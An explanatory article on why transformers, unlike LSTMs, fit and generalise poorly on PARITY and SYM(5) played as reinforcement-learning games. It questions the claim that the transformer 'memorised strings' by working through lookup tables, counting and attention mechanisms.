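# Memorising strings instead of tracking state: transformers on regular languages, and why their returns fall on longer inputs

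## Regular languages, states, and two ways to judge a string

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise by reading each string once, from left to right. The binary strings with an even number of 1s form one, as do the binary numerals divisible by five. Stephen Kleene invented regular expressions in the 1950s to analyse what an early model of neural networks could compute. The practical interest today is in tracking a situation that changes step by step. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a language model that has to match curly braces while writing JSON and an AI agent whose next action depends on what its earlier actions did to the environment.

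Most large language models are transformers, networks in which every past symbol stays available for later use. They can therefore judge a string in a second way, by keeping the history as it is and working out the answer only at the end. In *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs*, Lu, Shi and colleagues (2024) turned three regular languages into games and concluded that a transformer was doing this on one of them. They described this as "more like memorizing all the different strings" and blamed it for "lower final returns". To assess that explanation, we first need to define "memorizing", "returns" and the state, which the transformer did not keep.

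### PARITY, a machine with two states

PARITY is the set of binary strings with an even number of 1s. The machine that recognises it is a deterministic finite automaton, or DFA. As Erickson (2023), in *Finite-State Machines*, sets it out, an automaton has five parts: an alphabet, a finite set of states, a transition function that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol, a start state, and a set of accepting states. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, and otherwise rejects it. PARITY needs two states:

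| Current state | Next symbol is 0 | Next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (start, accepting) | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

If we write Even as 0 and Odd as 1, the whole table shrinks to one line, $s_t = (s_{t-1} + x_t) \bmod 2$, where $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state after it. Here is the automaton on the string 10110100:

| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
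| State after it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last state is 0, so the automaton accepts. The string contains four 1s, but the automaton never stored that count.

Michael Sipser's textbook chapter *Regular Languages* describes an input that stretches from here to the moon. A reader with a single sheet of paper could not write it all down, but could still work out its parity (whether it has an even or odd number of 1s) by noting only "even" or "odd" and switching at every 1.

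That one bit is enough because two histories with the same parity get the same result whatever symbols come next. For example, 10110 and 1 both contain an odd number of 1s, so adding the same symbols to each gives two strings that are either both in PARITY or both out of it. By contrast, 10110 and 11 differ even with nothing added, since 10110 is out of PARITY and 11 is in it. Erickson calls a continuation that puts one string in the language and the other out of it a distinguishing suffix. Two histories share a state if no such suffix exists.

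This definition depends only on the language, not on any machine. John Myhill and Anil Nerode connected it to automata in the 1950s by proving that a language is regular exactly when its histories fall into finitely many of these classes, and that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language. So the state is the part of the history that matters for the future. Any device that reads a string one symbol at a time, and can use only its current condition to judge it, must keep at least that information to judge PARITY correctly.

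There are $2^{25}$ = 33,554,432 binary strings of length 25, and PARITY divides them into two classes of equal size. One bit of state can therefore replace the 25 bits of the string. One bit is also enough for strings of length 1,000.

### EVEN PAIRS and SYM(5)

The other two languages in the study by Lu and colleagues make different demands on the state.

EVEN PAIRS is the set of binary strings whose first and last symbols are equal. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) describes the same set as the strings in which the adjacent pairs 01 and 10 add up to an even total, which is where the name comes from. Each of these pairs is a change of symbol, so a string with an even number of them ends with the symbol it began with. Our string 10110100 has five changes, begins with 1 and ends with 0, so it is not in the set.

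The state here must record the first symbol and the latest one. Delétang and colleagues refer to a two-state machine for this task, but an automaton in the sense above needs more states. The strings 00 and 11 are both in the language, but they cannot share a state, because adding a 0 keeps the first in the language and takes the second out. The automaton in *Regular Languages* has five states: one for the start and one for each of the four combinations of first and latest symbol. Only the first and last positions determine whether a string is in the language, however long it is, whereas in PARITY a change to any single symbol reverses the answer.

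SYM(5) is the hardest of the three. Its regular expression is `((0+1)^3(01*0+1))*`, where `+` means "or", `^3` means three times in a row, and `*` means any number of times, including none. A string belongs to the language if it splits into blocks, each made of any three symbols followed by either a single 1 or a 0, some 1s (perhaps none) and another 0. The smallest automaton has five states, which we can number 0 to 4, and state 0 is both the start and the only accepting state:

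| Current state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state on reading 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Next state on reading 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The table matches the expression. Any three symbols lead from state 0 to state 3. From there, a 1 closes the block, while a 0 leads to state 4. Any 1s leave the state unchanged until another 0 closes the block.

Each row of the table contains every state exactly once, so each symbol acts as a permutation, reordering the five states without merging any. Reading 0 moves all five in a cycle, while reading 1 cycles four of them and leaves state 4 in place. Lu and colleagues note that these two permutations generate all 120 orderings of the five states. This is because the string 0111 swaps states 3 and 4 and returns the other three to where they were, and rotations together with one swap of neighbours can produce any ordering.

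Order therefore matters in SYM(5) but not in PARITY. The string 10110100 passes through states 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and the automaton rejects it. The string 00110011 has the same four 0s and four 1s in another order, and the automaton accepts it. PARITY contains both. Counting symbols cannot settle membership in SYM(5), but the same is true of EVEN PAIRS, which contains 010 but not 001, so dependence on order is not enough to make a language hard. Lu and colleagues trace the difficulty to the group that the 120 permutations form. This group is not solvable, which means that it cannot be built up in stages from counters that wrap round, like PARITY's count modulo 2. If a widely held conjecture about circuits is true, no network of fixed depth and reasonable size can recognise SYM(5) once the strings are long enough. The automaton does scarcely more work for SYM(5) than for PARITY, because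 it makes one table lookup per symbol and has only five possible states to distinguish.

### What recurrence forces and attention permits

A recurrent model, such as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), works much as an automaton does. It has a hidden state $h_t$, a vector of fixed size, and at each step it applies the same function to the previous hidden state and the new symbol:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

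Liu, Ash and colleagues (*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, 2022) write the automaton's rule and the recurrent network's rule in the same form. They observe that a recurrent network can simulate any automaton as long as $f$ can represent the automaton's transition function.

A transformer uses attention instead. From each token (here, each symbol together with its position) an attention layer makes three vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at step $t$ is a weighted average of the values at all positions up to $t$, where the weights depend on how well the current query matches each key. Leaving out a scaling constant, it is

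$$a_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}\, v_i$$

The first formula contains one object from the past and the second contains $t$ of them.

In the recurrent model, earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through the hidden state $h_{t-1}$. If two histories produce the same hidden state, the model must treat all their continuations alike. A vector of fixed size and finite precision can take only finitely many values, while the number of possible histories is unlimited, so at some length different histories must produce the same vector. The model stays correct only if no continuation distinguishes those histories, which means they are in the same state as defined earlier.

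That argument bites only when strings are long enough to overflow the vector, and 25 bits do not overflow much. The LSTM that Lu and colleagues trained on these languages had a hidden state of 128 numbers, which is ample room for storing a 25-symbol string whole. At such lengths compression is a tendency of recurrent models more than a necessity. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, explain where the tendency comes from. A recurrent model cannot go back and recalculate, so training pushes it to work each symbol into the hidden state at the moment the symbol arrives. The step it learns is then the same at position 5 and at position 500. They call this an induction bias, after the induction step in a mathematical proof, and they express it as a condition on prediction: once the hidden state is known, the earlier symbols add nothing,

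$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t, h_t) = p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t).$$

Attention imposes no such condition. The keys and values for the first symbol are still available in full at step 25, so the model loses nothing by leaving them unused until then. A transformer could still keep a running state. As Liu and colleagues point out, one with as many layers as the string has symbols could imitate the automaton directly, with one transition in each layer. But transformers in practice are shallow. A model may have as few as six layers and an input of thousands of tokens, and this method would cover only the first six symbols. To get long strings right, a shallow transformer has to use a different method.

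### Three things called memorising

Memorisation in the literal sense means storing the answers to particular strings, and "lookup memorisation" is a fair name for it. A complete table for PARITY at length 25 would have 33,554,432 entries, each marked "in" or "out". Liu and colleagues grant that a network of constant depth could hold such a table, but it would have to be "exceptionally wide", because the number of entries multiplies with every extra symbol. The table would also contain nothing that bears on strings of length 26, so it would not make even systematic errors on them.

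A model can also use whole-history computation, in which it keeps the whole string and applies a rule to it at the end. For PARITY, it could count the 1s and check whether the total is even. For EVEN PAIRS, it could compare the first symbol with the last. The model stores the input but not the answers, and its rule can be right about strings that never appeared in training. Whether the rule also works on longer strings depends on the rule itself and on how precisely the network carries it out.

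The third term, "shortcut", is about speed. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution that reproduces the automaton's states on inputs of length $T$ with a network depth that grows more slowly than $T$, written $o(T)$. The giant lookup table is shallow enough to meet that definition, so they exclude it by also requiring that the network's width grow no faster than a polynomial in the string length, the number of states and the number of symbols. The remaining solutions compute over the whole history but use the structure of the automaton to skip most of its steps. For example, a single transformer layer can compute PARITY, with attention doing the sum and the small network after it taking the remainder modulo 2.

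Lu and colleagues describe the transformer on PARITY as processing the entire history through attention once the end symbol had arrived, which is whole-history computation. They interpret this as "memorizing all the different strings", which suggests a lookup table, a much stronger claim. Testing new strings of a familiar length can distinguish a lookup table from whole-history computation. A table has no answer for a 25-symbol string missing from the training data, whereas a computation that works at length 25 should handle it. Failure on longer strings alone does not distinguish them, because either one can fail there.

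### Games with hidden states, and what "returns" means

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The problem is a Markov decision process if the agent sees everything relevant about its environment at each step, and a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) if its observations may leave something out. A POMDP consists of hidden states, actions, a rule for how states change, a reward function, observations, and a rule for which observation each state produces. Many versions add a factor that discounts later rewards. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and in a POMDP it has to use the history of observations because the agent can't see the state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The return is the total reward in an episode, $R = \sum_t r_t$, or, in the discounted version that OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* also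 gives, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. When returns fall on longer inputs, the agent is earning less reward per episode.

In a POMDP, the counterpart to the automaton's state is the belief state, which summarises the agent's history as a probability for each hidden state the environment might be in. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) gives the standard result that the belief state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that has it can act optimally without anything else from the history. If the hidden state is the state of a known automaton and the agent sees every symbol, the belief state puts all its probability on one state. In a game built from PARITY, the agent therefore needs to keep only one bit of information about the symbols it has already read.

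## Turning a regular language into a game and measuring reward

Lu and colleagues asked whether a transformer can serve as the memory of a reinforcement-learning agent. Each of their agents combines a sequence model, which turns the observations so far into a vector, with a learning algorithm, which uses that vector to choose actions. Their argument against transformers starts by showing how to turn any regular language into a POMDP. An agent that plays this POMDP perfectly must also recognise the language. So if a sequence model cannot recognise some regular language, no agent built on it can solve POMDPs in general.

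### The rules

To build the game, take the automaton for a language and add an end symbol, #, to its alphabet. The hidden state of the game is a pair $(q, w)$, where $q$ is the automaton's current state and $w$ is the symbol it will read next. The agent sees $w$ but never $q$. At every step it chooses "accept" or "reject". An episode runs as follows:

1. The automaton begins in its start state, and the first symbol is random.
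2. If the symbol is 0 or 1, the agent earns nothing, whichever action it chooses. The automaton moves to its next state and another random symbol appears.
3. If the symbol is #, the episode ends. The agent earns 1 if it accepts a string that is in the language or rejects one that is not, and otherwise 0.

Here is the PARITY game on our string 10110100, again with 0 for Even and 1 for Odd:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
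|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol $w$ (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | # |
| Automaton's state $q$ (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for "accept" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for "reject" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game has only six hidden states, since two automaton states combine with three symbols. For SYM(5) there are fifteen.

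The agent's actions have no effect on the string, so it doesn't have to plan as it would in most reinforcement-learning problems, where its actions change the situations it faces later. The first eight actions can be anything, and only the answer at # counts. The game is therefore a classification task, which makes it a fairly clean test of memory.

The recipe shows that POMDPs include problems as hard as any regular language. This is a worst-case result, so it does not establish how many POMDPs of practical interest are that hard. Lu and colleagues say they found no existing POMDP with discrete states that corresponds to a language as hard as SYM(5).

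### What a return is worth

Since the only reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected undiscounted return is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 \cdot P(\text{right}) + 0 \cdot P(\text{wrong}) = P(\text{right}).$$

A return of 0.9 therefore means that the agent judges 90% of the strings correctly.

On PARITY, a return of 0.5 is no better than chance. Exactly half of the binary strings of any nonzero length have an even number of 1s, so an agent that always accepts or flips a coin gets 0.5 on average. The same is true of EVEN PAIRS for strings of two or more symbols.

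SYM(5) has a different baseline. Each symbol permutes the automaton's five states, so random input soon makes all five about equally likely, and only one accepts. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, about 20% of strings of length 25 are in the language. An agent that always rejects would earn 0.80 without learning anything about the strings, so the same return on PARITY and SYM(5) can reflect very different amounts of learning.

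Discounting would also make returns fall on longer strings, even for a perfect agent. Lu and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a perfect agent has a discounted return of $0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$ if it answers after 25 symbols and 0.56 if it answers after 57. To compare different lengths, we need the undiscounted sum of rewards, which is 1 for a perfect agent at any length.

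### Three agents and their training

The agent learned with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates a value $Q(h, a)$ for each history $h$ and action $a$. This value is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then continues as well as it can. The agent normally takes the action with the higher estimate, but during training it sometimes takes a random one, a feature of the code that Lu and colleagues adapted from *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023).

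At the end symbol #, the correct values are 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. Before that, they don't depend on the automaton's state. With $k$ steps to go, a perfect agent will earn its reward whether the automaton is in Even or Odd, so both actions are worth $0.99^k$. A network can therefore get every earlier value right without computing the parity.

Lu and colleagues paired the DQN with three sequence models. One was a small transformer of the GPT type and another was an LSTM. The third was a linear recurrent unit, or LRU, which also carries a hidden state from step to step but updates it by a simpler rule:

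$$h_t = \Lambda h_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $u_t$ comes from the new symbol, and $\Lambda$ multiplies each number in the hidden state by its own fixed factor. All the non-linear processing happens between layers, outside the recurrence. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this model, unlike an LSTM, has no theoretical guarantee of handling every regular language.

| | GPT | LSTM | LRU |
|---|---|---|---|
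| Size of the vector for each symbol | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Hidden size | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| Layers | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The GPT had two attention heads in each layer. On their other tasks, Lu and colleagues placed two more layers of 256 units between the sequence model and the action values. They left these out for the regular languages, so the sequence model had to do nearly all of the computation itself.

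Each language came in three versions with increasing maximum lengths. Lu and colleagues' plots show training runs of 400,000, 1 million and 2 million steps. Their published command for PARITY specifies 40,000 episodes and a "max training length" of 25. Since 40,000 episodes of 25 steps make 1 million, the middle run probably used length 25. If the other two runs also had 40,000 episodes, their lengths would be 10 and 50.

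The maximum length doesn't show how often shorter strings came up, and neither the paper nor the instructions for its code state how the lengths were chosen. In the recipe, every symbol is random, including #. If 0, 1 and # were equally likely, a third of the episodes would contain no binary symbols, the average string would have two, and only about one episode in 25,000 would reach 25. An agent could then earn nearly the full reward while doing very badly at length 25. The step counts suggest that the training strings were much longer, because 40,000 episodes fill 1 million steps only if nearly all of them last about 25 steps. However, 1 million may have been only the upper limit.

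The tests beyond the training range are easier to interpret. Lu and colleagues trained the agents on lengths up to $n = 25$, then tested them at about half that length and at 26, 27, 28, 29, 33, 41 and 57. They averaged the results over five runs with different random starting points (seeds).

### Results on the three languages

| | EVEN PAIRS | PARITY | SYM(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return at trained lengths | All three models solve even the longest version | LSTM well ahead of LRU and GPT | GPT worst, and unable to solve the middle version |
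| Return beyond length 25 | LSTM best; GPT ahead of LRU, but fails at longer lengths | LSTM best; LRU well ahead of GPT | LSTM best; LRU well ahead of GPT |
| Silhouette score, LRU | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Silhouette score, GPT | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Silhouette score, LSTM | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The silhouette scores measure whether a model's internal vectors group together by hidden state. Lu and colleagues collected the vector that each sequence model passed on at every step and labelled it with the true pair $(q, w)$. For each vector, let $a$ be its average distance to the others with the same label, and $b$ its average distance to those of the nearest other label. The score is

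$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

averaged over all the vectors. It is close to 1 when each state has its own tight, well-separated cluster, about 0 when the clusters overlap, and negative when vectors tend to be closer to another state's cluster than to their own.

They also plotted the vectors from strings of length 25 with t-SNE, which places high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay together. On PARITY, the GPT's vectors grouped almost entirely by the current symbol, so vectors at a 0 were close together whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. This fits the score of −0.03, since (Even, 0) and (Odd, 0) have different labels but occupy the same region. In the plots for the LSTM and the LRU, the vectors for even and odd parity formed separate groups.

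On EVEN PAIRS, the GPT's vectors also didn't clearly record the state in the middle of a string, but they separated well at the end symbol. Lu and colleagues infer that the GPT read the first symbol directly at that point, which attention makes easy. They attribute the LRU's score of only 0.02 to its trouble retaining the first symbol.

SYM(5) was the GPT's worst language on every measure. Lu and colleagues tried larger GPTs at length 25, with more units and more layers, and found no significant improvement. They connect this with their theorem on the limits of fixed-depth transformers. But the theorem implies only that failure must begin at some unspecified length, so it does not predict failure at 25. Perhaps the larger networks could represent a solution at this length, but DQN training did not find it.

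Even the best of these scores are low. A score of 0.12 means that vectors with the same label are only about 12% closer to each other than to the nearest other group. The scores suggest a difference between the models, but a low score doesn't prove that a model fails to represent the state. A model could store the parity exactly in one of 128 numbers and still score close to zero if the other 127 varied for unrelated reasons.

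### Longer training and longer tests

Returns that "fall on longer inputs" may refer to two separate findings. The first concerns fitting. An agent trained on strings of up to 50 symbols may earn a lower return on its training lengths than a separate agent trained on strings of up to 10 symbols earns on its own. The second concerns length generalisation, where a single agent trains on strings of up to 25 symbols and then does worse at 57. Lu and colleagues make this distinction in their theory and give a separate theorem for each case.

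The paper uses the phrase "lower final returns" in its discussion of fitting to describe where the GPT's learning curve ended on PARITY, compared with the recurrent models' curves. All three models could fit short versions of the games, and the differences emerged as the maximum length increased.

The GPT may instead have fit poorly because it had not trained for long enough. Lu and colleagues note in their introduction that transformers in reinforcement learning tend to need more data than recurrent models do, then argue that transformers cannot solve POMDPs "even with massive data". But the regular-language runs lasted at most 2 million steps, probably with the same 40,000 episodes at every length. These experiments show which model learned more from a fixed and fairly small amount of training. They leave open whether the GPT would have caught up if given ten or a hundred times as much.

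Failure beyond length 25 is harder to attribute to too little training, because more episodes of the same lengths may not help. Another possible cause is the way the GPT represents position. It adds a vector for each position to the vector for each symbol, and it doesn't learn in training how to use the vectors for positions such as 40 or 57. The GPT could therefore have a rule for PARITY that works up to length 25 but fail on longer strings because the later position vectors are unfamiliar. On EVEN PAIRS, the GPT did better than the LRU beyond the training range and failed only at still longer lengths, so what it had learned was at least partly usable on strings longer than any it had seen.

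### Was the transformer memorising strings?

Taken literally, "memorizing all the different strings" means that the GPT stored a lookup table. That can't explain any success at length 25, because there are 33,554,432 strings of that length and 40,000 episodes can cover at most 0.12% of them. Even the largest budget for the regular languages, 2 million steps, would allow only about 77,000 episodes of 25 symbols plus an end symbol, or 0.2% of the strings. An agent that remembered every training string and guessed on all the others would have a return of 0.501.

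The complete table also would not fit into the network. The two layers of a GPT of this size contain roughly 100,000 weights, or about 3 million bits at 32 bits per weight. A table with one bit for every string needs over 33 million bits.

The GPT quite plausibly memorised some of its training strings. A DQN stores past episodes and learns from them repeatedly. With 40,000 updates on batches of 64 episodes, each training string would have been replayed about 64 times on average. But this repetition would not help the agent with a new string.

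Short strings are another matter. There are only 1,024 strings of length 10, so in 40,000 episodes of that length each would appear about 39 times. A table would work very well there and then collapse at length 25, which is broadly the pattern that Lu and colleagues describe for the GPT, with good fits on short versions and poor ones on long versions. The unknown distribution of training lengths therefore makes a large difference to what the returns can tell us. Suppose that an agent stores the right answer for every PARITY string in 40,000 training episodes, guesses on all others, and then faces new episodes with the same mix of lengths:

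| Lengths of the strings | Return from a lookup table |
|---|---|
| All of length 25 | 0.50 |
| Every length from 1 to 25 equally often | 0.72 |
| #, 0 and 1 equally likely at every step | 0.99 |

A high return on a mixture of lengths would not rule out a table of memorised strings, but a return clearly above 0.5 on strings of length 25 alone would. If the GPT achieved that on PARITY, it had learned a rule that worked on new strings. Otherwise, it had failed to learn the task at that length, and calling this "memorizing" would be misleading. Lu and colleagues could have settled this by keeping some strings of each length out of training and reporting the returns on them separately.

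A more charitable reading of "memorising" is that the GPT kept different histories separate when it could have merged them, as the automaton merges 10110 and 1. That would be whole-history computation, and the plots give it some support, since the GPT showed no sign of merging histories before the end symbol. Lu and colleagues also use the word loosely when they write that a model can solve EVEN PAIRS by "memorizing the first character". There it means keeping part of the input, and it counts as a strength.

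The game gave the GPT no reason to track the parity in the middle of the string. At step 12, it earned no reward for doing so, and the correct action values were the same for both parities. The LSTM had the same reward, but it could not go back to earlier symbols at the end, so its hidden state was likely to reflect the parity along the way. We should therefore expect a transformer to lack these clusters in the middle of the string whether it plays PARITY perfectly or badly.

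The study's own results point against the claim that late use of the history caused the lower returns. On EVEN PAIRS, the GPT also waited until the end to use the history, and its silhouette score was about as poor as on PARITY, yet it solved the longest version. On PARITY, the LRU had the best silhouette score of the three models, slightly above the LSTM's, but the LSTM earned clearly higher returns. Even within these nine combinations of model and language, whether a model's vectors cluster by state does not predict its return very well.

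A better explanation starts from what the agent has to compute at the end, which involves only two symbols on EVEN PAIRS but all of them on PARITY. As an illustration, suppose that an agent misreads each symbol independently with probability 1%. On PARITY two misreadings cancel out, so it answers correctly whenever the number of misreadings is even, and its expected return on strings of length $n$ is

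$$\frac{1 + 0.98^n}{2}.$$

The agent would earn 0.80 at length 25 and 0.66 at length 57, but on EVEN PAIRS it would earn 0.98 at any length. Returns can therefore fall steadily on longer inputs even if the agent has memorised no strings, because a small error has more chances to occur.

The formula also applies to an agent that tracks the state but updates it incorrectly in 1% of steps, so a falling return is not evidence for one strategy over the other. The recurrent agent's inductive bias helps it in training, because training that removes errors at one position tends to remove them at the others. For a transformer that answers from the whole history, the outcome depends on how it finally combines the symbols and whether that calculation stays accurate as the number of symbols grows.

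## How attention can answer from the whole history

A transformer that answers at the end of a string must reduce all the symbols to one answer in a fixed number of layers. It can do this in at least four ways. All four work on strings as short as 10110100, but they differ enormously in the resources they need, and they fail on different inputs.

### Looking up the string

To look up a string, a transformer first has to turn it into a single key. Attention can do this if the value at each position is the symbol multiplied by its binary place value. For a string of length 8, the place values are 128, 64 and so on down to 1. With equal weights on all eight positions, the output for 10110100 is (128 + 32 + 16 + 4)/8 = 22.5, and no other string of length 8 produces this number. The feed-forward layer, a small network that follows attention at each position, then needs a detector that outputs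 "in" for 22.5.

Liu and colleagues show how to build a detector like this from four units that together output the stored answer for one value and zero for all others. A table of all 256 strings of length 8 would therefore take 1,024 units, and one for length 25 would take 134 million.

An agent can only guess at a string that isn't in its table. Suppose that the table holds $N$ different strings of length $n$, and that $c$ is the share of all strings of that length that it covers. On PARITY the agent is always right about the covered strings and right about half of the others:

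$$\mathbb{E}[R] = c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}, \qquad c = \min\left(1, \frac{N}{2^n}\right)$$

For a table with room for 65,536 strings, this gives:

| Length of the strings | 16 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share covered | 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/512 |
| Expected return | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The agent's advantage over guessing halves with every extra symbol. An agent that misreads 1% of the symbols would still have a return of 0.83 at length 20. The table above assumes that the agent refills its memory with strings of the new length. If it had stored all the strings of length 16 and then received strings of length 17, its return would immediately fall to 0.50.

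Kajitsuka and Sato (2024) proved in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* that a transformer with about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters can hold any such table of answers to $N$ strings, and that some tables require that many, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assume that the vectors for different symbols are a minimum distance apart. The length of the strings, $n$, then has almost no effect on the number of parameters needed, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If the model must give an answer at every position rather than only at the end, it needs about $\sqrt{nN}$ parameters.

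Length matters again if the table has to be complete, since $N$ is then $2^n$ and $\sqrt{N}$ grows by 41% with each added symbol. At length 25, $\sqrt{N}$ is only about 5,800. This is compatible with the earlier estimate that a complete table would not fit into a GPT with 100,000 weights, because the smaller count requires much more precise weights. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, proved that if each parameter has a fixed number of digits, a transformer needs about $N$ parameters to memorise certain sets of $N$ strings, even if it can write out intermediate steps first (a chain of thought). An arbitrary list of $N$ yes-or-no answers contains $N$ bits, which the weights have to store, so with only 5,800 parameters, each would need thousands of bits.

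These theorems give the network size needed to store arbitrary answers. The answers for PARITY follow a rule, and a network that uses the rule can be far smaller.

### Fetching the symbols that matter

EVEN PAIRS depends only on a string's first and last symbols, so a transformer can ignore the rest. At the last symbol of 10110100, the query matches the key for position 1, and attention returns the value stored there, a 1. A residual connection, which carries a layer's input past it unchanged, supplies the current symbol, a 0. The feed-forward layer compares the two and rejects the string because they differ. It has to handle only four combinations of symbols, regardless of the string's length.

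In the game that Lu and colleagues built, the agent answers at the end symbol #, so it has to fetch the last binary symbol too. A second attention head can do that by attending to the previous position. Their GPT had two heads in each layer, which is just enough.

Attention never puts all of its weight on one position, and a position with a fixed lead in score gets less of the weight as the string gets longer. If the first position scores 5 points higher than each of the others, it receives 95% of the weight in a string of 8 symbols but only 73% in a string of 57, because more positions share the weight. Liu and colleagues prove that the total error in the weights is at most $2Te^{-\gamma}$ for a string of length $T$ and a lead of $\gamma$, so a lead that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough to keep the error small.

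Attention can also find the latest symbol of a certain kind. Liu and colleagues use this for a memory unit, an automaton whose inputs either write a new value or leave the old one in place. They give position $j$ a score of $j/T$ if it contains a write and $j/T - 1$ if it doesn't. If the 1s in 10110100 are writes and the 0s do nothing, the scores are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
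|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 0.125 | −0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0 |

Position 6 has the highest score, and it is the latest 1. But the scores of two neighbouring writes differ by only $1/T$, so the network has to multiply the scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than the length. A factor that suits strings of length 25 may be too small for a much longer string, so that attention is spread over the last few writes.

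Retrieval is no help on PARITY, where every symbol matters and the network would need a separate head for each position.

### Counting the 1s

For PARITY, attention can give every position the same weight and average the symbols. On 10110100 the average is 4/8. The feed-forward layer converts the average back to a count of 4 and outputs "in", because 4 is even.

The network needs some information about length as well as the average, because the string 10 also has an average of one half but contains only one 1. Yu and colleagues prove that, without position information, a transformer that answers directly cannot distinguish strings that repeat the same symbol a different number of times. It cannot tell 1 from 11, for example, because averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are, yet PARITY contains 11 and not 1. An end symbol removes this particular obstacle, because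 1s make up half of 1# and two-thirds of 11#.

Liu and colleagues solve the problem by adding a padding position at the start, which receives just enough attention to keep the divisor the same at every step. For strings of up to $T$ symbols, attention then outputs the number of 1s divided by $2T$. With $T = 8$, the output for 10110100 is 4/16.

Decoding this output is the difficult part, because the right answer reverses each time the count rises by one ("in" for 0, "out" for 1, "in" for 2), so no single threshold will do. Liu and colleagues give the feed-forward layer a separate detector for each possible count, again made of four units. Strings of length 25 have 26 possible counts, so they need 104 units, compared with 134 million for a table of the strings themselves. The units also have to be more sensitive on longer strings, because changing one symbol in a string of length $n$ moves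 the average by only $1/n$.

This gives "memorizing" a more plausible meaning than the literal one, since Liu and colleagues note that the feed-forward layer has to memorise which counts are even. Its table covers counts from 0 to 25 and has no entry for 26. A layer with a periodic activation function, such as a sine, could avoid this, since a wave that alternates at every whole number keeps alternating beyond the largest count in training.

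Suppose that an agent has correct entries for every count from 0 to 25, counts perfectly at any length, and guesses whenever there are more than 25 1s. On random strings, its expected return would be:

| Length of the strings | 25 | 33 | 41 | 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with more than 25 1s | 0% | 0.1% | 6% | 79% |
| Expected return | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

As inputs get longer, returns barely change at first, then fall quickly as the typical count moves past the end of the table. Training may also leave gaps inside the table. Only 326 of the 33,554,432 strings of length 25 contain 23 or more 1s, so 40,000 random training strings would probably include none of them.

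### Combining neighbouring segments

Counting ignores order, so it can't solve SYM(5). A transformer can preserve the order by combining neighbouring segments in a tree. On PARITY, the first layer replaces the pairs 10, 11, 01 and 00 with their parities, 1, 0, 1 and 0. The second layer combines these into 1 and 1, and the third combines those into 0, so the number of 1s is even.

For SYM(5), each segment needs more than one bit. The network doesn't yet know which state the automaton was in when the segment began, so it has to record where the segment would lead from each of the five states. Here is the whole tree for 10110100:

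| Segment | From state 0 | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 01 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 00 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1011 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0100 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10110100 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

We fill in the row for 1011 by following its two segments in order. The segment 10 leads from state 0 to state 2, and 11 leads from state 2 back to state 0. The automaton starts in state 0, so the last row shows that it ends in state 4 after the whole string, the same result as reading the symbols one by one.

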